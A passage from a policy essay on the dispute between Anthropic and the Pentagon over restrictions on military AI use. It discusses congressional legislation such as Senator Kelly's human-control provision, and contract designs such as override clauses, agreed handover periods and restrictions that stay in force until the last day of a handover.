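A law would also answer the strongest objection to the red lines, that elected governments rather than companies should decide how the military uses its tools. Wildeford warns that if every contractor could veto particular uses, corporate boards would collectively shape military doctrine. He calls the Pentagon's principle entirely defensible but thinks its threats were a terrible way to enforce it. Kat Duffy likewise writes that setting limits on AI in war and surveillance is "a job for Congress", not for a company's terms of service.

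This objection supports Congress more clearly than it supports a defense secretary. An official who demands every use the law has not yet forbidden is relying on the absence of legislation about a new technology, which is weak evidence of what voters want. Until Congress legislates, a lab that declines to sell for some uses is not overruling anyone, as long as the government is free to buy elsewhere.

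Congress has moved slowly. In late February, four senior senators from both parties sent a letter urging Anthropic and the Pentagon to keep talking, shortly before the talks ended. By June, Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon set reporting requirements for large AI contractors but issue only voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

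Kelly's provision deals with lethal force, so it would not settle the argument over surveillance. The details of any weapons rule will also matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes giving a human operator at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision, because with less time approval becomes a formality. That might work for choosing a building to strike, but it would be much harder to apply to a swarm of incoming drones.

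Even a good statute depends on how officials interpret it, often in secret. Carson's mosque example shows how much discretion one undefined word can give them. Congress would need to define surveillance to include searches of purchased data, and give someone outside the Pentagon the power to check how officials interpret the law.

### Terms and exits agreed in advance

A lab can partly protect itself by settling the terms before the military builds its systems around the model, which reduces the risk of hold-up for both sides. OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work until it thought its safeguards were ready. Wildeford warns that labs may conclude from Hegseth's threats that they should never enter classified networks.

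An early agreement can still be reopened, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's, so the contract also has to settle what happens when one side wants new terms. For instance, it could keep the old terms in force until both sides agree to new ones, and make termination with notice the only remedy if they don't. A court might not let the Pentagon give up its power to exclude a dangerous supplier, but an official who had accepted such a clause would find it harder to call the supplier dangerous for relying on it.

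The wording of a commitment also needs care. According to Zvi, the Pentagon offered Anthropic a promise to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought the phrase would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate. There could be an honest reason for it, since an enemy might learn to use the override, but the parties could have named only that exception.

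An agreed handover period addresses the Pentagon's fear of losing a model in the middle of an operation. In the earlier example, a hurried switch lost the government 35. If a one-year handover cut that loss to 10, leaving would be worth 65 instead of 40. That is still less than the 80 from the restricted model, but the gap is much smaller.

The lab gives up some bargaining power, but it can then answer the charge that it might suddenly cut off the military. This seems a good trade for a lab that wants to keep a few fixed limits and doesn't plan to use the military's dependence to demand more.

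The contract should also keep the restrictions in force until the last day of the handover. Otherwise an official could announce that the government was leaving the lab, then demand unrestricted service for the remaining months. By then the lab would already have lost the business and would have only the punishment left to fear.
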